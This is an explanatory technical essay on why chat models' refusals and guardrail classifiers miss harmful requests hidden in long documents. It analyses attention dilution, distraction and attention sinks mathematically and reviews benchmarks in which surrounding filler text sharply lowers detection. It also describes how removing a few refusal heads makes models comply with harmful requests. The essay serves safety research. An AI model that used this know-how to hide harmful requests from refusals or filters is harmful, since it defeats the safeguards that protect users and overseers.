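# Attention Dilution and Distraction as Causes of Weakened Harm Recognition in Long Contexts

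## How language models attend to text and refuse harmful requests

Large language models are programs that continue a text one piece at a time. Developers train the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, and many services add a separate model that screens inputs and outputs. Both safeguards can fail when the harmful words are inside a long document. Models use a mechanism called attention to weigh the different parts of their input. One proposed explanation for the failures is that harmful words get a smaller share of the weight as the amount of other text grows, which weakens the signal that would trigger a refusal.

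Long contexts can greatly weaken a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) took 100 harmful requests from a standard test set, placed each one word for word at a random point in book text, and followed it with a neutral question. Without the book text, Google's Gemini-3-flash fulfilled none of the requests. It fulfilled 28 of the same requests in a context of 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 45 at 64,000 tokens.

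Gemini-3-flash is the extreme case. Across the study's 15 models, the average share of requests left unfulfilled fell only from 100% to 95%, and several models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fulfilled none at any length. These figures may overstate the models' safety, because any reply short of full compliance counted as safe, even if the model had overlooked the request and talked about the book. GPT-oss-20b did miss some requests when Fu and colleagues hid harmless ones in the same way, recovering 95% of them without book text and 75% at 64,000 tokens.

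The other kind of safeguard is a guardrail model, which only labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Researchers usually measure its unsafe recall, the share of unsafe inputs that it labels unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) surrounded unsafe texts with Wikipedia articles and found that the unsafe recall of LlamaGuard3-8B, a widely used guardrail model, fell from 66% at about 250 words to 14.5% at about 32,000 words.

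Evidence on the attention explanation comes from both guardrail models and chat models, and findings about one do not automatically apply to the other. A guardrail model only has to detect harm, so when it wrongly labels text "safe", it has usually failed to recognize the harm. A chat model has to recognize the harm and then refuse, although it is also trained to help with whatever the user asks, and it can fail at either step.

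Below, "harmful passage" means the words that should trigger a refusal or an "unsafe" verdict, and "filler" means the harmless text around them. Many papers call these the "needle" and the "haystack".

### From tokens to a decision

A model turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position, and the running total is called the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and feed-forward blocks (MLPs), which transform what is already at a position. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) conclude in *From Detection to Refusal* that only attention heads can locate a harmful word elsewhere in the input, because an MLP works on one position at a time and cannot compare tokens.

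A head working at position $n$ computes a query vector $q_n$ for that position and a key vector $k_i$ for every position $i$ up to and including it. The scaled product of the two is a relevance score, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into weights:

$$s_i = \frac{q_n \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights $\alpha_i$ are all positive and sum to 1. The head uses them to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds the result (after a linear map) to the residual stream at position $n$.

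The attention mass on a stretch of text is the sum of the weights that one position gives to its tokens. The weights a position gives to all tokens add up to 1, so more mass on one stretch leaves less for the others. Much of the weight goes to attention sinks, usually the first token, which carry little relevant content, and this leaves less for meaningful text.

The decision token is the last position of the input, from which the model produces its verdict or the first word of its reply. In a chat model it is normally a piece of formatting, because the software wraps the user's message in a template before the model processes it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the residual stream at the decision token carried the equivalent of about 9 to 15 independent dimensions in four open-weight models. Positions inside the text had more than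 33 in the three models with a reported comparison. The details of a request are not stored at the decision token, so attention heads have to bring in whatever information the decision needs.

Attention heads can pass information about a harmful passage to the decision token in more than one step. A head in an early layer can copy information about a harmful word to an intermediate token, and a head in a later layer can copy it from there. Low direct attention from the decision token to the harmful passage is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the information has been lost.

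### How a refusal forms

The standard reference point is Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream over each set at the template tokens that follow the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

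This gives one candidate vector per layer and template position. The refusal direction, $r$, is the candidate that best controlled refusal on held-out instructions. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing the component along $r$ from the residual stream sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding $r$ made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

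The component of an activation along $r$ can therefore be used to measure how close a model is to refusing, though Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens after it. This seems to match the relay described above, in which harm is registered at one token and acted on at a later one.

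*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) suggests that attention supplies the evidence that a prompt is harmful and late MLPs turn that evidence into a refusal. The paper compared 18 pairs of models before and after chat training. Even before chat training, a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless prompts more easily from the output of attention than from the output of the MLPs, most clearly in early layers. Chat training mainly changed the MLPs. In all 18 pairs they came to push harder toward refusal on harmful prompts, and the median share of that push coming from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

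*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, a "gate" head in a middle layer attends strongly to the sensitive word in politically sensitive prompts and passes a signal to "amplifier" heads in later layers, which strengthen the push toward refusal. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, not to the sensitive word. In the much smaller Qwen 1.8B Chat, however, Arditi and colleagues found that the eight heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction normally attended to the instruction itself. This difference matters for long inputs because filler can weaken the late heads directly if they attend to the harmful words, but has to act on the gate if they only pass on its signal.

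Refusal seems to depend on a small share of a model's components. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced safe behaviour to 3.03% of attention heads and 0.79% of neurons, and removing these raised the rate of harmful compliance from 0.8% to 96.9%. *SafeEvo* (2026) likewise isolated refusal circuits containing under 1% of a model's parameters. Averaging attention over all heads could therefore hide a large change in the few heads involved in refusal.

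Refusal does not require attention. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that a rotation can map the refusal direction from a transformer, the standard attention-based design, to Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention, and that the direction still controls refusal there. Because Falcon-Mamba has no attention weights to dilute, something other than attention dilution must be the cause if it also misses harmful passages in long inputs.

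### Harm-detection heads and refusal heads

Chu and colleagues give definitions precise enough to test. They wrote 51 pairs of prompts, equal in length and nearly identical in wording, in which a small change of words makes one prompt harmful and leaves the other neutral. For each head $h$ they compared the attention that the final input token gives to the changed words in the two versions:

$$D_h = \text{average over pairs of } \left[ A_h^{\text{harmful}} - A_h^{\text{neutral}} \right]$$

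where $A_h$ is the mean attention weight on the tokens that differ. A harm-detection head is a head with a large positive $D_h$. It attends to the word when the word is harmful and much less when a harmless word stands in the same place. Most of these heads lie in the early and middle layers.

Refusal heads act later, while the model writes its reply. For each layer, Chu and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the reply's tokens and defined the refusal direction as the difference between replies to harmful prompts and replies to neutral ones. They then projected each head's average output onto this direction. Heads with a large positive projection are refusal heads because they push the model toward refusing.

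Other papers define "safety heads" differently, so two studies that use the term may be describing different heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranks heads by the absolute size of their projection onto the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, which comes from the template tokens before the reply begins. Because absolute size ignores sign, the list can include heads that push strongly against refusal.

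The score $D_h$ measures attention from the decision token to the harmful words, which a long input might reduce. But the pairs are short prompts, and a head that picks out one dangerous word among a dozen tokens may not do so among 50,000.

### The explanation as a chain of four links

The attention explanation makes four claims in sequence:

1. The context grows. More filler surrounds a harmful passage that stays the same.
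2. Attention to the harmful passage falls, as measured by the attention mass that the decision token gives it.
3. The internal harm signal falls. In a chat model this is the component along the refusal direction. In a guardrail model it is the margin between the model's scores for "unsafe" and "safe".
4. Refusal or detection fails. The chat model complies, or the guardrail model answers "safe".

Chen and colleagues test the same sequence in guardrail models, calling it "attention, logit and behaviour" (a logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token). Each link needs its own evidence, because one change does not guarantee the next. Attention mass could fall in heads unrelated to safety. It could also fall in harm-detection heads without doing damage, if later components amplify the remaining signal. Frank's gate head, for example, contributes less than 1% of the final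 output signal but still influences several later heads. Finally, the harm signal could shrink but stay above the level at which the model refuses.

Attention to the harmful passage can fall in two ways. Dilution occurs when additional tokens take up a share of the attention, even though the passage's own relevance scores stay the same. Distraction occurs when the model's relevance scores shift toward other content or another task.

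A softmax calculation shows the difference between dilution and distraction. Suppose ten harmful tokens each have a score of 2 and a hundred filler tokens each have a score of 0. The attention mass on the harmful tokens is then 0.42. With a thousand filler tokens, it drops to 0.07, which is dilution. If there are still only a hundred filler tokens but their scores rise to 2, as might happen if the filler were relevant to the user's question, the mass drops to 0.09, which is distraction. The results are almost equal, so we can't tell which of the two occurred from a measured fall in attention mass alone.

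Holding the length of the text fixed can separate distraction from dilution. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) tracked attention to harmful requests while an automated attack repeatedly altered a fixed number of added tokens. They expressed the attention mass on each request as a fraction of its value when the request stood alone. In Gemma2-9B-It, the median fraction across heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end. The number of tokens stayed constant, so this further loss was distraction. Arditi and colleagues found similarly that, in Qwen 1.8B Chat, adversarial text suppressed the refusal signal and drew attention away from the instruction, while random text of the same length left the signal high. The effect of ordinary long documents is harder to interpret because they add tokens and may also change the attention scores.

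Four rival explanations predict some of the same failures:

- Learning by example: the long prompt contains demonstrations of compliance, and the model picks up the pattern from them without any change to its weights.
- Unfamiliar lengths: safety training used mostly short text, so the model works badly on long inputs whatever share of them is harmful.
- Unstated intent: the harmful aim is nowhere written out, and the model does not infer it or does not judge what it has inferred. (When Fu and colleagues split requests into fragments, the average share of unfulfilled requests fell from 100% to between 52% and 60% with no filler at all.)
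- Recognition that survives but is overruled: the model still represents the request as harmful, and something downstream keeps that from becoming a refusal.

The last of these is the hardest to tell apart from dilution by behaviour alone, since the model complies in both cases. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded requests, runs into the same problem and points out that the two causes call for opposite remedies: more or better safety data if the model has stopped registering harm, and a repair to the step that reads out the signal if the model registers harm but complies anyway. Refusal rates could not distinguish the two, and the study withdrew its attempt to do so with a probe inside the model.

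## What the mathematics of attention predicts for long inputs

The softmax formula is enough to work out how fast filler should take attention away from a harmful passage. Take one attention head at the decision token, and suppose that each of the $n$ tokens in the harmful passage scores $s$ higher than each of $N$ filler tokens. Only differences between scores matter in a softmax, so we can set the filler's score to 0. Each filler token then adds $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator, each harmful token adds $e^s$, and the attention mass on the passage is

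$$A = \frac{n e^s}{n e^s + N}$$

For a passage of 50 tokens with $s = 4$, the numerator is about 2,730. With 200 filler tokens, the passage gets 2,730/2,930, or 93%, of the attention. With 32,000, it gets 8%, although its scores haven't changed.

The passage receives half of the attention when $n e^s = N$, so it needs a score advantage of $s = \ln(N/n)$. This is 1.4 with 200 filler tokens and about 6.5 with 32,000, and each doubling of the filler adds 0.69. The required advantage grows only with the logarithm of length, but if a head's scores stay fixed, the passage's share will eventually drop below half as filler is added.

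Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a version that doesn't assume equal filler scores. If at least $m$ other tokens score within $\Delta$ of a target token, the target's weight is at most $1/(1 + m e^{-\Delta})$, which is the formula above for a one-token passage. They also planted a single-line bug in a code repository, or one faulty entry in a bank's transaction log, and found that the accuracy of Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters fell sharply as the surrounding material grew longer. This is consistent with the formula but doesn't isolate the effect it describes, because adding code also adds code that resembles the bug.

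### Why attention disperses

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives the most general result. If all attention scores lie within a range of width $\delta$, every attention weight in an input of $L$ tokens lies between $e^{-\delta}/L$ and $e^{\delta}/L$. A finite vocabulary keeps the scores within some fixed range at every layer. In a standard transformer whose heads attend to the whole input, every weight must therefore approach zero as the input grows.

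The proof doesn't give the length at which this starts to matter, because that depends on $\delta$. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average $\delta$ of 5.7 across the heads of Google's Gemma 2B and 5.8 across those of Gemma 7B. The advantage $s$ cannot exceed $\delta$, so a head with Gemma 7B's average $\delta$ could give a 50-token passage at most 34% of its attention among 32,000 filler tokens. But the largest values of $\delta$ were 14.8 in Gemma 2B and 32.7 in Gemma 7B, and a head with an advantage that large would give the filler almost none of its attention. Dispersion is inevitable as the input grows without limit, but a very selective head could avoid it at the lengths people use. Whether harm-detection heads are that selective is an empirical question.

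In a toy experiment, the same group trained a model with a single attention head to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% at 16 items to 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384, and its attention weights became more uniform as the sets grew.

Real filler tokens don't all score the same, which creates a second way for harm recognition to fail. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) points out that the highest score among the distractors rises with the number of candidates, even if the typical distractor is no more relevant. If filler scores are normally distributed, the highest of $N$ lies roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.3 with 200 tokens and 4.6 with 32,000. A long document is thus more likely to contain a few tokens that outscore the harmful passage by chance.

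How much filler lowers accuracy should depend heavily on what it contains. Liu (2026) tested this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* on five open models with at most 3 billion parameters. Each input contained a statement assigning a secret code to a noun and ended with a request for that code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was 96% to 99% accurate when the statement was surrounded by 32,000 tokens of numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. When the filler instead consisted of statements in the same format as the target, accuracy was 11% to 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the loss came from statements that gave the same noun a different code.

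Liu also measured attention to the target statement in the eight heads that attended to it most in a short context. Across 126,473 trials, a logarithmic function of that attention explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss of confidence in the right answer, depending on the model. The logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention to the target fell to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. If harm detection has a similar threshold, attention to a harmful passage could fall a long way with no visible effect before the model abruptly stopped recognizing the harm.

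Two things limit how far this evidence applies to harm recognition. Liu didn't intervene on attention, so the evidence is predictive rather than causal. The retrieval question also names its target, which should give the target a large $s$. A user who asks for a summary of a report doesn't point to a harmful passage inside it, so the passage's advantage may be much smaller.

### Attention sinks

The formula also needs a term for the attention sink, usually the first token. If the sink contributes a fixed weight $K$ to the denominator, then

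$$A = \frac{n e^s}{n e^s + N + K}$$

The table continues the example, with $n = 50$ and $s = 4$, and compares no sink with a sink of weight 10,000.

| Filler tokens | Passage's share, no sink | Passage's share, with sink | Sink's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 93% | 21% | 77% |
| 2,000 | 58% | 19% | 68% |
| 8,000 | 25% | 13% | 48% |
| 32,000 | 8% | 6% | 22% |

The sink lowers the passage's share at every length, but it also makes the decline gentler because the filler adds to a denominator that is already large. Going from 200 to 32,000 filler tokens multiplies the denominator by 12 without the sink and by 3.5 with it. With the sink, filler has little effect until its total weight approaches the sink's. In guardrail models, Chen and colleagues measured declines by factors of 3.0 to 5.1 over a similar range of lengths. This is closer to the prediction with a sink, but their measurements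 are averages over all heads and can't confirm it.

The strength of the example's sink is realistic. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token in a typical prompt. *FocuSFT* (2026) found that only 13.5% of a model's attention reached the content of the context after standard fine-tuning. The sink's share also seems to shrink with length, as it does in the last column. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proportion of heads with a strong sink tends to fall as inputs get longer.

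Attention on a sink distorts a head's output less than attention on filler. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the first token's value vector is near zero. Attending to that token therefore adds almost nothing to the head's output, so a head with 21% of its attention on the harmful passage and 77% on the sink produces a weak but fairly clean signal. Filler tokens have ordinary value vectors, so they mix unrelated content into the output as they take over the sink's share of attention.

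The usual explanation for this wasted attention goes back to Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first tokens are convenient because every later token can attend to them. To show how much models depend on these tokens, Xiao and colleagues restricted Llama-2-13B to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks worked almost as well (5.60), so the tokens mattered because of their position rather than their meaning.

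*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers tasks in which a model must act at a trigger token and do nothing elsewhere. It proves that any softmax model that solves such a task well must attend to a sink when processing the other tokens. Models with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, solved the same task without a sink.

Barbero and colleagues add that sinks keep tokens from blending into one another over many layers. If they are right, longer training inputs should produce stronger sinks. In small models they trained from scratch, sinks were nearly absent with training contexts of 128 tokens and much more common with longer ones. They also describe a head in Gemma 7B that activates sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and attends to the first token otherwise. A harm-detection head could plausibly work the same way, in which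 case the harmful word would compete with the sink for attention even in a short prompt.

### A test that tells dilution from distraction

A fall in attention mass fits both dilution and distraction, but a ratio can separate them. Take two stretches of text, $P$ and $Q$, that stay in the input while filler grows, such as the harmful passage and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). For one head at one position, both masses have the same denominator, which cancels:

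$$\frac{\text{mass on } P}{\text{mass on } Q} = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in Q} e^{s_j}}$$

Neither the added filler nor the sink appears in this ratio, so it is the same at every length as long as the scores of $P$ and $Q$ stay fixed. Suppose the harmful passage is the one from the example and a 100-token system prompt scores 1. The ratio is then about 10 to 1 with either 200 or 32,000 filler tokens. If it drops to 3 to 1, the scores have moved relative to each other by $\ln(10/3)$, or about 1.2.

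An unchanged ratio is weaker evidence, because the scores of both stretches could have fallen equally relative to the filler, or the new filler could score higher than the old. A useful second check is the ratio of attention per token in the passage to attention per token in the filler, which Chen and colleagues computed to find selective heads. In the simple model this ratio equals $e^s$, so it too should stay constant under pure dilution.

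The ratio of attention on $P$ to attention on $Q$ has to be measured within a single head. Suppose one head gives $P$ a weight of 8 and $Q$ a weight of 2, and has no sink. Another gives $P$ a weight of 2 and $Q$ a weight of 8, and has a sink of weight 990. If we average the two heads' attention before taking the ratio, it falls from 3.7 with 10 filler tokens to 1.0 with 100,000. No score changes, but the filler dilutes the head without a sink much faster.

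In a related calculation on real attention, shifted scores mattered more than added tokens. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to name the document that answers a query, with the whole collection in its context. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the share of attention on the right document fell from 82% to 0.2% in the heads that did the retrieving. The odds of attention landing on that document rather than any other fell by a factor of about 2,800. The growth of the collection accounts for a factor of 20, and the remaining factor of 140 came from the right document's score falling relative to the rest. Gollapudi and colleagues call the whole effect "attention dilution", but most of it is not dilution under the definitions used here. Some of the factor of 140 may reflect harder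 competition, since the larger collections held more documents chosen to resemble the right one.

The right document's highest score also fell in absolute terms, from 25.3 to 13.9. In this model documents cannot attend to one another, and their distance from the query is fixed, so the document's keys were practically the same in both collections. The query vector must have changed, since earlier layers had built it by attending to the whole collection. Dilution in early layers can apparently shift scores in later ones. A positive ratio test therefore shows that scores moved at a given head, but not that the filler itself was distracting.

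### Attention designs that counter dispersion

If the needed advantage grows with the logarithm of length, one fix is to multiply the scores by that logarithm. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, let a 162-million-parameter model learn its own multiplier for each input length, and the learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. Scalable-Softmax therefore multiplies every score by $c \ln L$, where $L$ is the number of tokens and $c$ is a learned constant. With $c = 0.168$, which makes the average multiplier 1 over Nakanishi's 1,024-token training sequences, the share in the example without a sink falls only from 91% to 62%. Models trained with Scalable-Softmax retrieved hidden facts fairly accurately at up to ten times their training length. Switching to it after training helped less and worsened performance on short contexts.

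Theorists disagree about the right multiplier. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives $\log n$ for a model in which the gaps between the top scores stay constant as the input length $n$ grows. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that it can be $\sqrt{\log n}$, $\log n$ or $(\log n)^2$, depending on how many competing tokens have scores close to the top score. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) reports that several methods for extending context, including YaRN and a scaling associated with the Qwen models, already adjust scores to keep attention selective at long lengths. The assumption of fixed scores does not hold in models that use these methods, so dilution should be milder than the basic formula predicts.

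Other designs replace the softmax. One of them, α-entmax, gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that $k$ equally high-scoring tokens keep all of the attention at any length if they lead the rest by at least $k^{-(\alpha-1)}/(\alpha-1)$. For 50 tokens and $\alpha = 1.5$, that lead is about 0.28. Sigmoid attention without normalization computes each token's weight independently. Filler therefore cannot reduce the weight on the harmful passage, although the filler's own contributions still add up in the output. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with this kind of attention and found no attention sinks. Veličković and colleagues caution that ranking items becomes harder without normalization.

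Gollapudi and colleagues compared several fixes on the same retrieval task. With 10,000 documents, their unmodified model named the right document for 0.2% of queries on one benchmark. Training with a learned sink raised this only to 2.5%, as the formula would suggest, since a constant in the denominator can't restore the right document's lost share of attention. Logarithmic scaling raised it to about 17%. Passing only the 256 highest-scoring documents to the later layers, which reduces $N$ directly, raised it to 18.8%. Even with logarithmic scaling, the right document received only about 2% of the retrieval heads' attention, so a small share can still carry usable information.

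### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one head attending directly from the decision token to the harmful passage, so it ignores relays through intermediate tokens. A token just after the passage can attend only to what precedes it, so if the passage opens the document, few other tokens compete for that token's attention. Barbero and colleagues bound the influence of one token on another by summing all paths between them, each weighted by the product of the attention weights along it. Bansal and colleagues prove that, within one attention layer, a later token can pick up the target's signal only in proportion to its attention to the target. A relay therefore helps if an intermediate token attended strongly to the passage, but that token must then compete for the decision token's attention.

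Heads also differ too much for one curve to describe a whole model. In the layer that Gollapudi and colleagues examined most closely, six of the 16 heads retrieved documents and six others acted as sinks. Including the sinks in an average would have hidden most of the collapse. Some heads can still locate a passage when the layer's combined scores no longer do. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, while the combined scores did so for only 6%.

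Position encodings, which represent token positions, also affect the scores. ALiBi adds a term to each score that depends on the distance between the two tokens. Rotary encoding, which is more common, rotates queries and keys so that their score depends on that distance. Filler between the harmful passage and the decision token can therefore change $s$ as well as $N$, which is one reason a passage's place in the input can matter. Distance can reduce accuracy even when the filler doesn't compete for attention. When Liu hid neutral filler from attention but left the position numbers unchanged, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell to about 50%, although the same filler had almost no effect on accuracy when it was visible. Liu attributes the drop to the absence of such gaps in training.

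This complicates the ratio test. Filler placed after both stretches cannot alter their keys, because tokens attend only backward, but it moves both farther from the decision token. Filler placed before them preserves those distances but can alter their keys in later layers. Running the test with filler in each position would help separate the effect of distance from the effect of altered keys.

Some models also use sliding windows, in which certain heads attend only to the most recent tokens. For such a head, the formula applies only inside the window, and the window's size limits the amount of filler. Once the harmful passage is outside the window, its share of that head's attention is zero, however high it would have scored. The information can then reach the decision token only through relays or other heads that attend to the whole input. Chen and colleagues took internal measurements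 only on six guardrail models with full attention, so their results don't show how models with sliding windows behave.

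## Experiments on detecting harmful text buried in long inputs

If filler takes attention away from a harmful passage, a model whose only task is to spot harm should miss more harmful text as the filler grows. Chen and colleagues tested this on 13 guardrail models. They collected prompts and model replies, each labelled safe or unsafe, from 17 existing safety datasets, whose texts average between 8 and about 270 words. They surrounded each text with passages from English Wikipedia until the input reached one of eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words, and varied the text's position in the input.

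Some encyclopedia passages could deserve an "unsafe" label themselves, so Chen and colleagues ran several guardrail models over the filler and discarded any chunk that any model flagged. This keeps the labels reliable, but it also removes harmless text that guardrails tend to mistake for harm, which makes the filler blander than many real documents.

The benchmark has 2,200 unsafe and 1,600 safe inputs at each length. Two of the 13 models, both from the Qwen3Guard family, can also answer "controversial". Chen and colleagues scored both models twice, counting "controversial" as unsafe in a strict setting and as safe in a loose one, which makes 15 configurations. Unsafe recall fell by an average of 50 points from the shortest inputs to the longest. Safe recall, the share of safe inputs that a model labels safe, changed by only about one point on average. The table gives results for six of the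 15 configurations, in percent.

| Guardrail model | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Safe recall, shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 81.1 to 79.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 67.2 to 77.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 | 84.8 to 95.3 |
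| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 | 92.1 to 85.0 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 92.1 to 98.3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 83.8 to 56.9 |

Much of the decline occurs while inputs are still fairly short. LlamaGuard3-8B's score fell 28 points as inputs grew from 256 to 1,024 words, a length that should not in itself be difficult for any current model.

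The decline was not monotonic for every model, although the paper describes it that way. NemotronGuardV2-8B reached its low at 4,096 words and then regained 8 points. NemotronGuardV3-8B rose from 14.1% to 16.9% between the two longest lengths in the published table, and LlamaGuard4-12B rose from 7.0% to 7.3%. Extra filler can only lower the harmful passage's share of attention, so something besides dilution must also affect these models' verdicts on long inputs.

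### Missed harm, unreadable output and a drift toward "safe"

On long inputs, a few models stopped producing a verdict in the required format, and Chen and colleagues counted every unreadable output as a wrong answer. At 32,768 words, this happened on 39.7% of inputs for WildGuard-7B and 36.0% for NemotronGuardV3-8B. These outputs explain why both models' safe recall also collapsed, and WildGuard's near-zero unsafe recall reflects both unreadable outputs and missed harm. Unreadable outputs can't explain the overall result, though, because 11 of the 15 configurations produced them on fewer than 0.3% of the longest inputs and still lost between 41 and 66 points of unsafe recall.

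ShieldGemma-9B labelled every input safe at 16,384 words and beyond, but this is not evidence of dilution because the model is built on Gemma 2, which accepts at most 8,192 tokens. Its fall from 41.5% to 6.7% between 256 and 4,096 words occurred within that limit.

The stable average for safe recall hides a drift. In the same 11 configurations safe recall rose, by 3 to 17 points, so these models became more inclined to answer "safe" whatever the input contained. In principle a stricter threshold could cause this by itself, with the models registering harm as well as before but requiring more of it. Signal detection theory has a measure, $d'$, that separates a shifted threshold from a weaker ability to tell harmful from harmless:

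$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{unsafe recall}) - \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{safe recall})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If a model's internal scores for safe and unsafe inputs are normally distributed with equal spread, $d'$ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and it does not change when the threshold moves. As inputs grow from 256 to 32,768 words, $d'$ falls from 1.83 to 1.05 for LlamaGuard3-8B and from 2.19 to 1.24 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B in the strict setting. These models became worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless text, in addition to any change in threshold. Dilution would also explain the rise in safe recall, since filler should weaken the effect of innocent wording that causes false alarms.

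### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler also makes an input longer, and length alone could reduce recall. Chen and colleagues therefore built a second set of inputs without filler by repeating each unsafe text until it reached the target length. Averaged over the 13 models, with the two Qwen models in their strict setting, unsafe recall on these repeated texts fell from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768, a loss of 18 points. With filler, it fell from 76.0% to 25.1%, a loss of 51 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause of the decline and that length accounts for the smaller remainder.

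The conclusion is plausible, but repetition is a weak control because it adds evidence along with length. A 100-word passage fits into 32,768 words about 328 times, and the guardrail has to catch only one copy. If the copies were independent, a 0.34% chance of catching each one would give a recall of 67.5%. Real copies are far from independent, but length could still badly damage the recognition of a single passage while barely affecting the repeated set, in which case the 18 points understate its effect.

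The 18 points could also overstate the effect, since some of them may come from how unusual an input of 300 identical paragraphs is.

A cleaner control would keep a single harmful passage and the full input length but stop the filler from competing for attention. This is hard to arrange because when Liu hid filler from attention in the retrieval tests described earlier, the gap in position numbers lowered accuracy by itself.

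Chen and colleagues also grouped their filler inputs by the harmful text's share of the words. The models caught 73.7% of unsafe prompts that made up at least half of the input, and 31.7% of those that made up less than 0.5%. For model replies, the rate fell from 83.5% to 33.6%. But a harmful text's share usually drops that low because the input is long, so these figures again don't separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Comparing short and long harmful passages in inputs of equal length would separate the two.

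### How the content of the filler matters

Half of the benchmark's filler is random Wikipedia chunks, and the other half is the chunks closest in meaning to the text being tested. On a simple distraction account, related filler should hurt detection more, because it competes with the passage for attention in any head that responds to the passage's subject. Liu found that pattern in retrieval, where statements about the same noun caused most of the errors.

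Guardrail models showed the opposite effect, with unsafe recall averaging 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with related filler than with random filler at all eight lengths. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B was the only exception among the 15 configurations. The effect was two to three times as large for model replies as for prompts. Chen and colleagues call this priming, meaning that filler on the same topic keeps the model sensitive to risk.

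Priming makes sense because a misdirected attention head can still retrieve content on the relevant subject. In Liu's task, a head that attends to the wrong statement returns the wrong code. But when a model judges whether a text is harmful, a head that attends to a filler article on explosives still returns content about explosives, which may push the verdict the same way a harmful passage on explosives would. If this is right, related filler should also cause more false alarms on safe texts. The published comparison covers only unsafe recall, so it can't show whether the model detects harm better or is just more likely to answer "unsafe".

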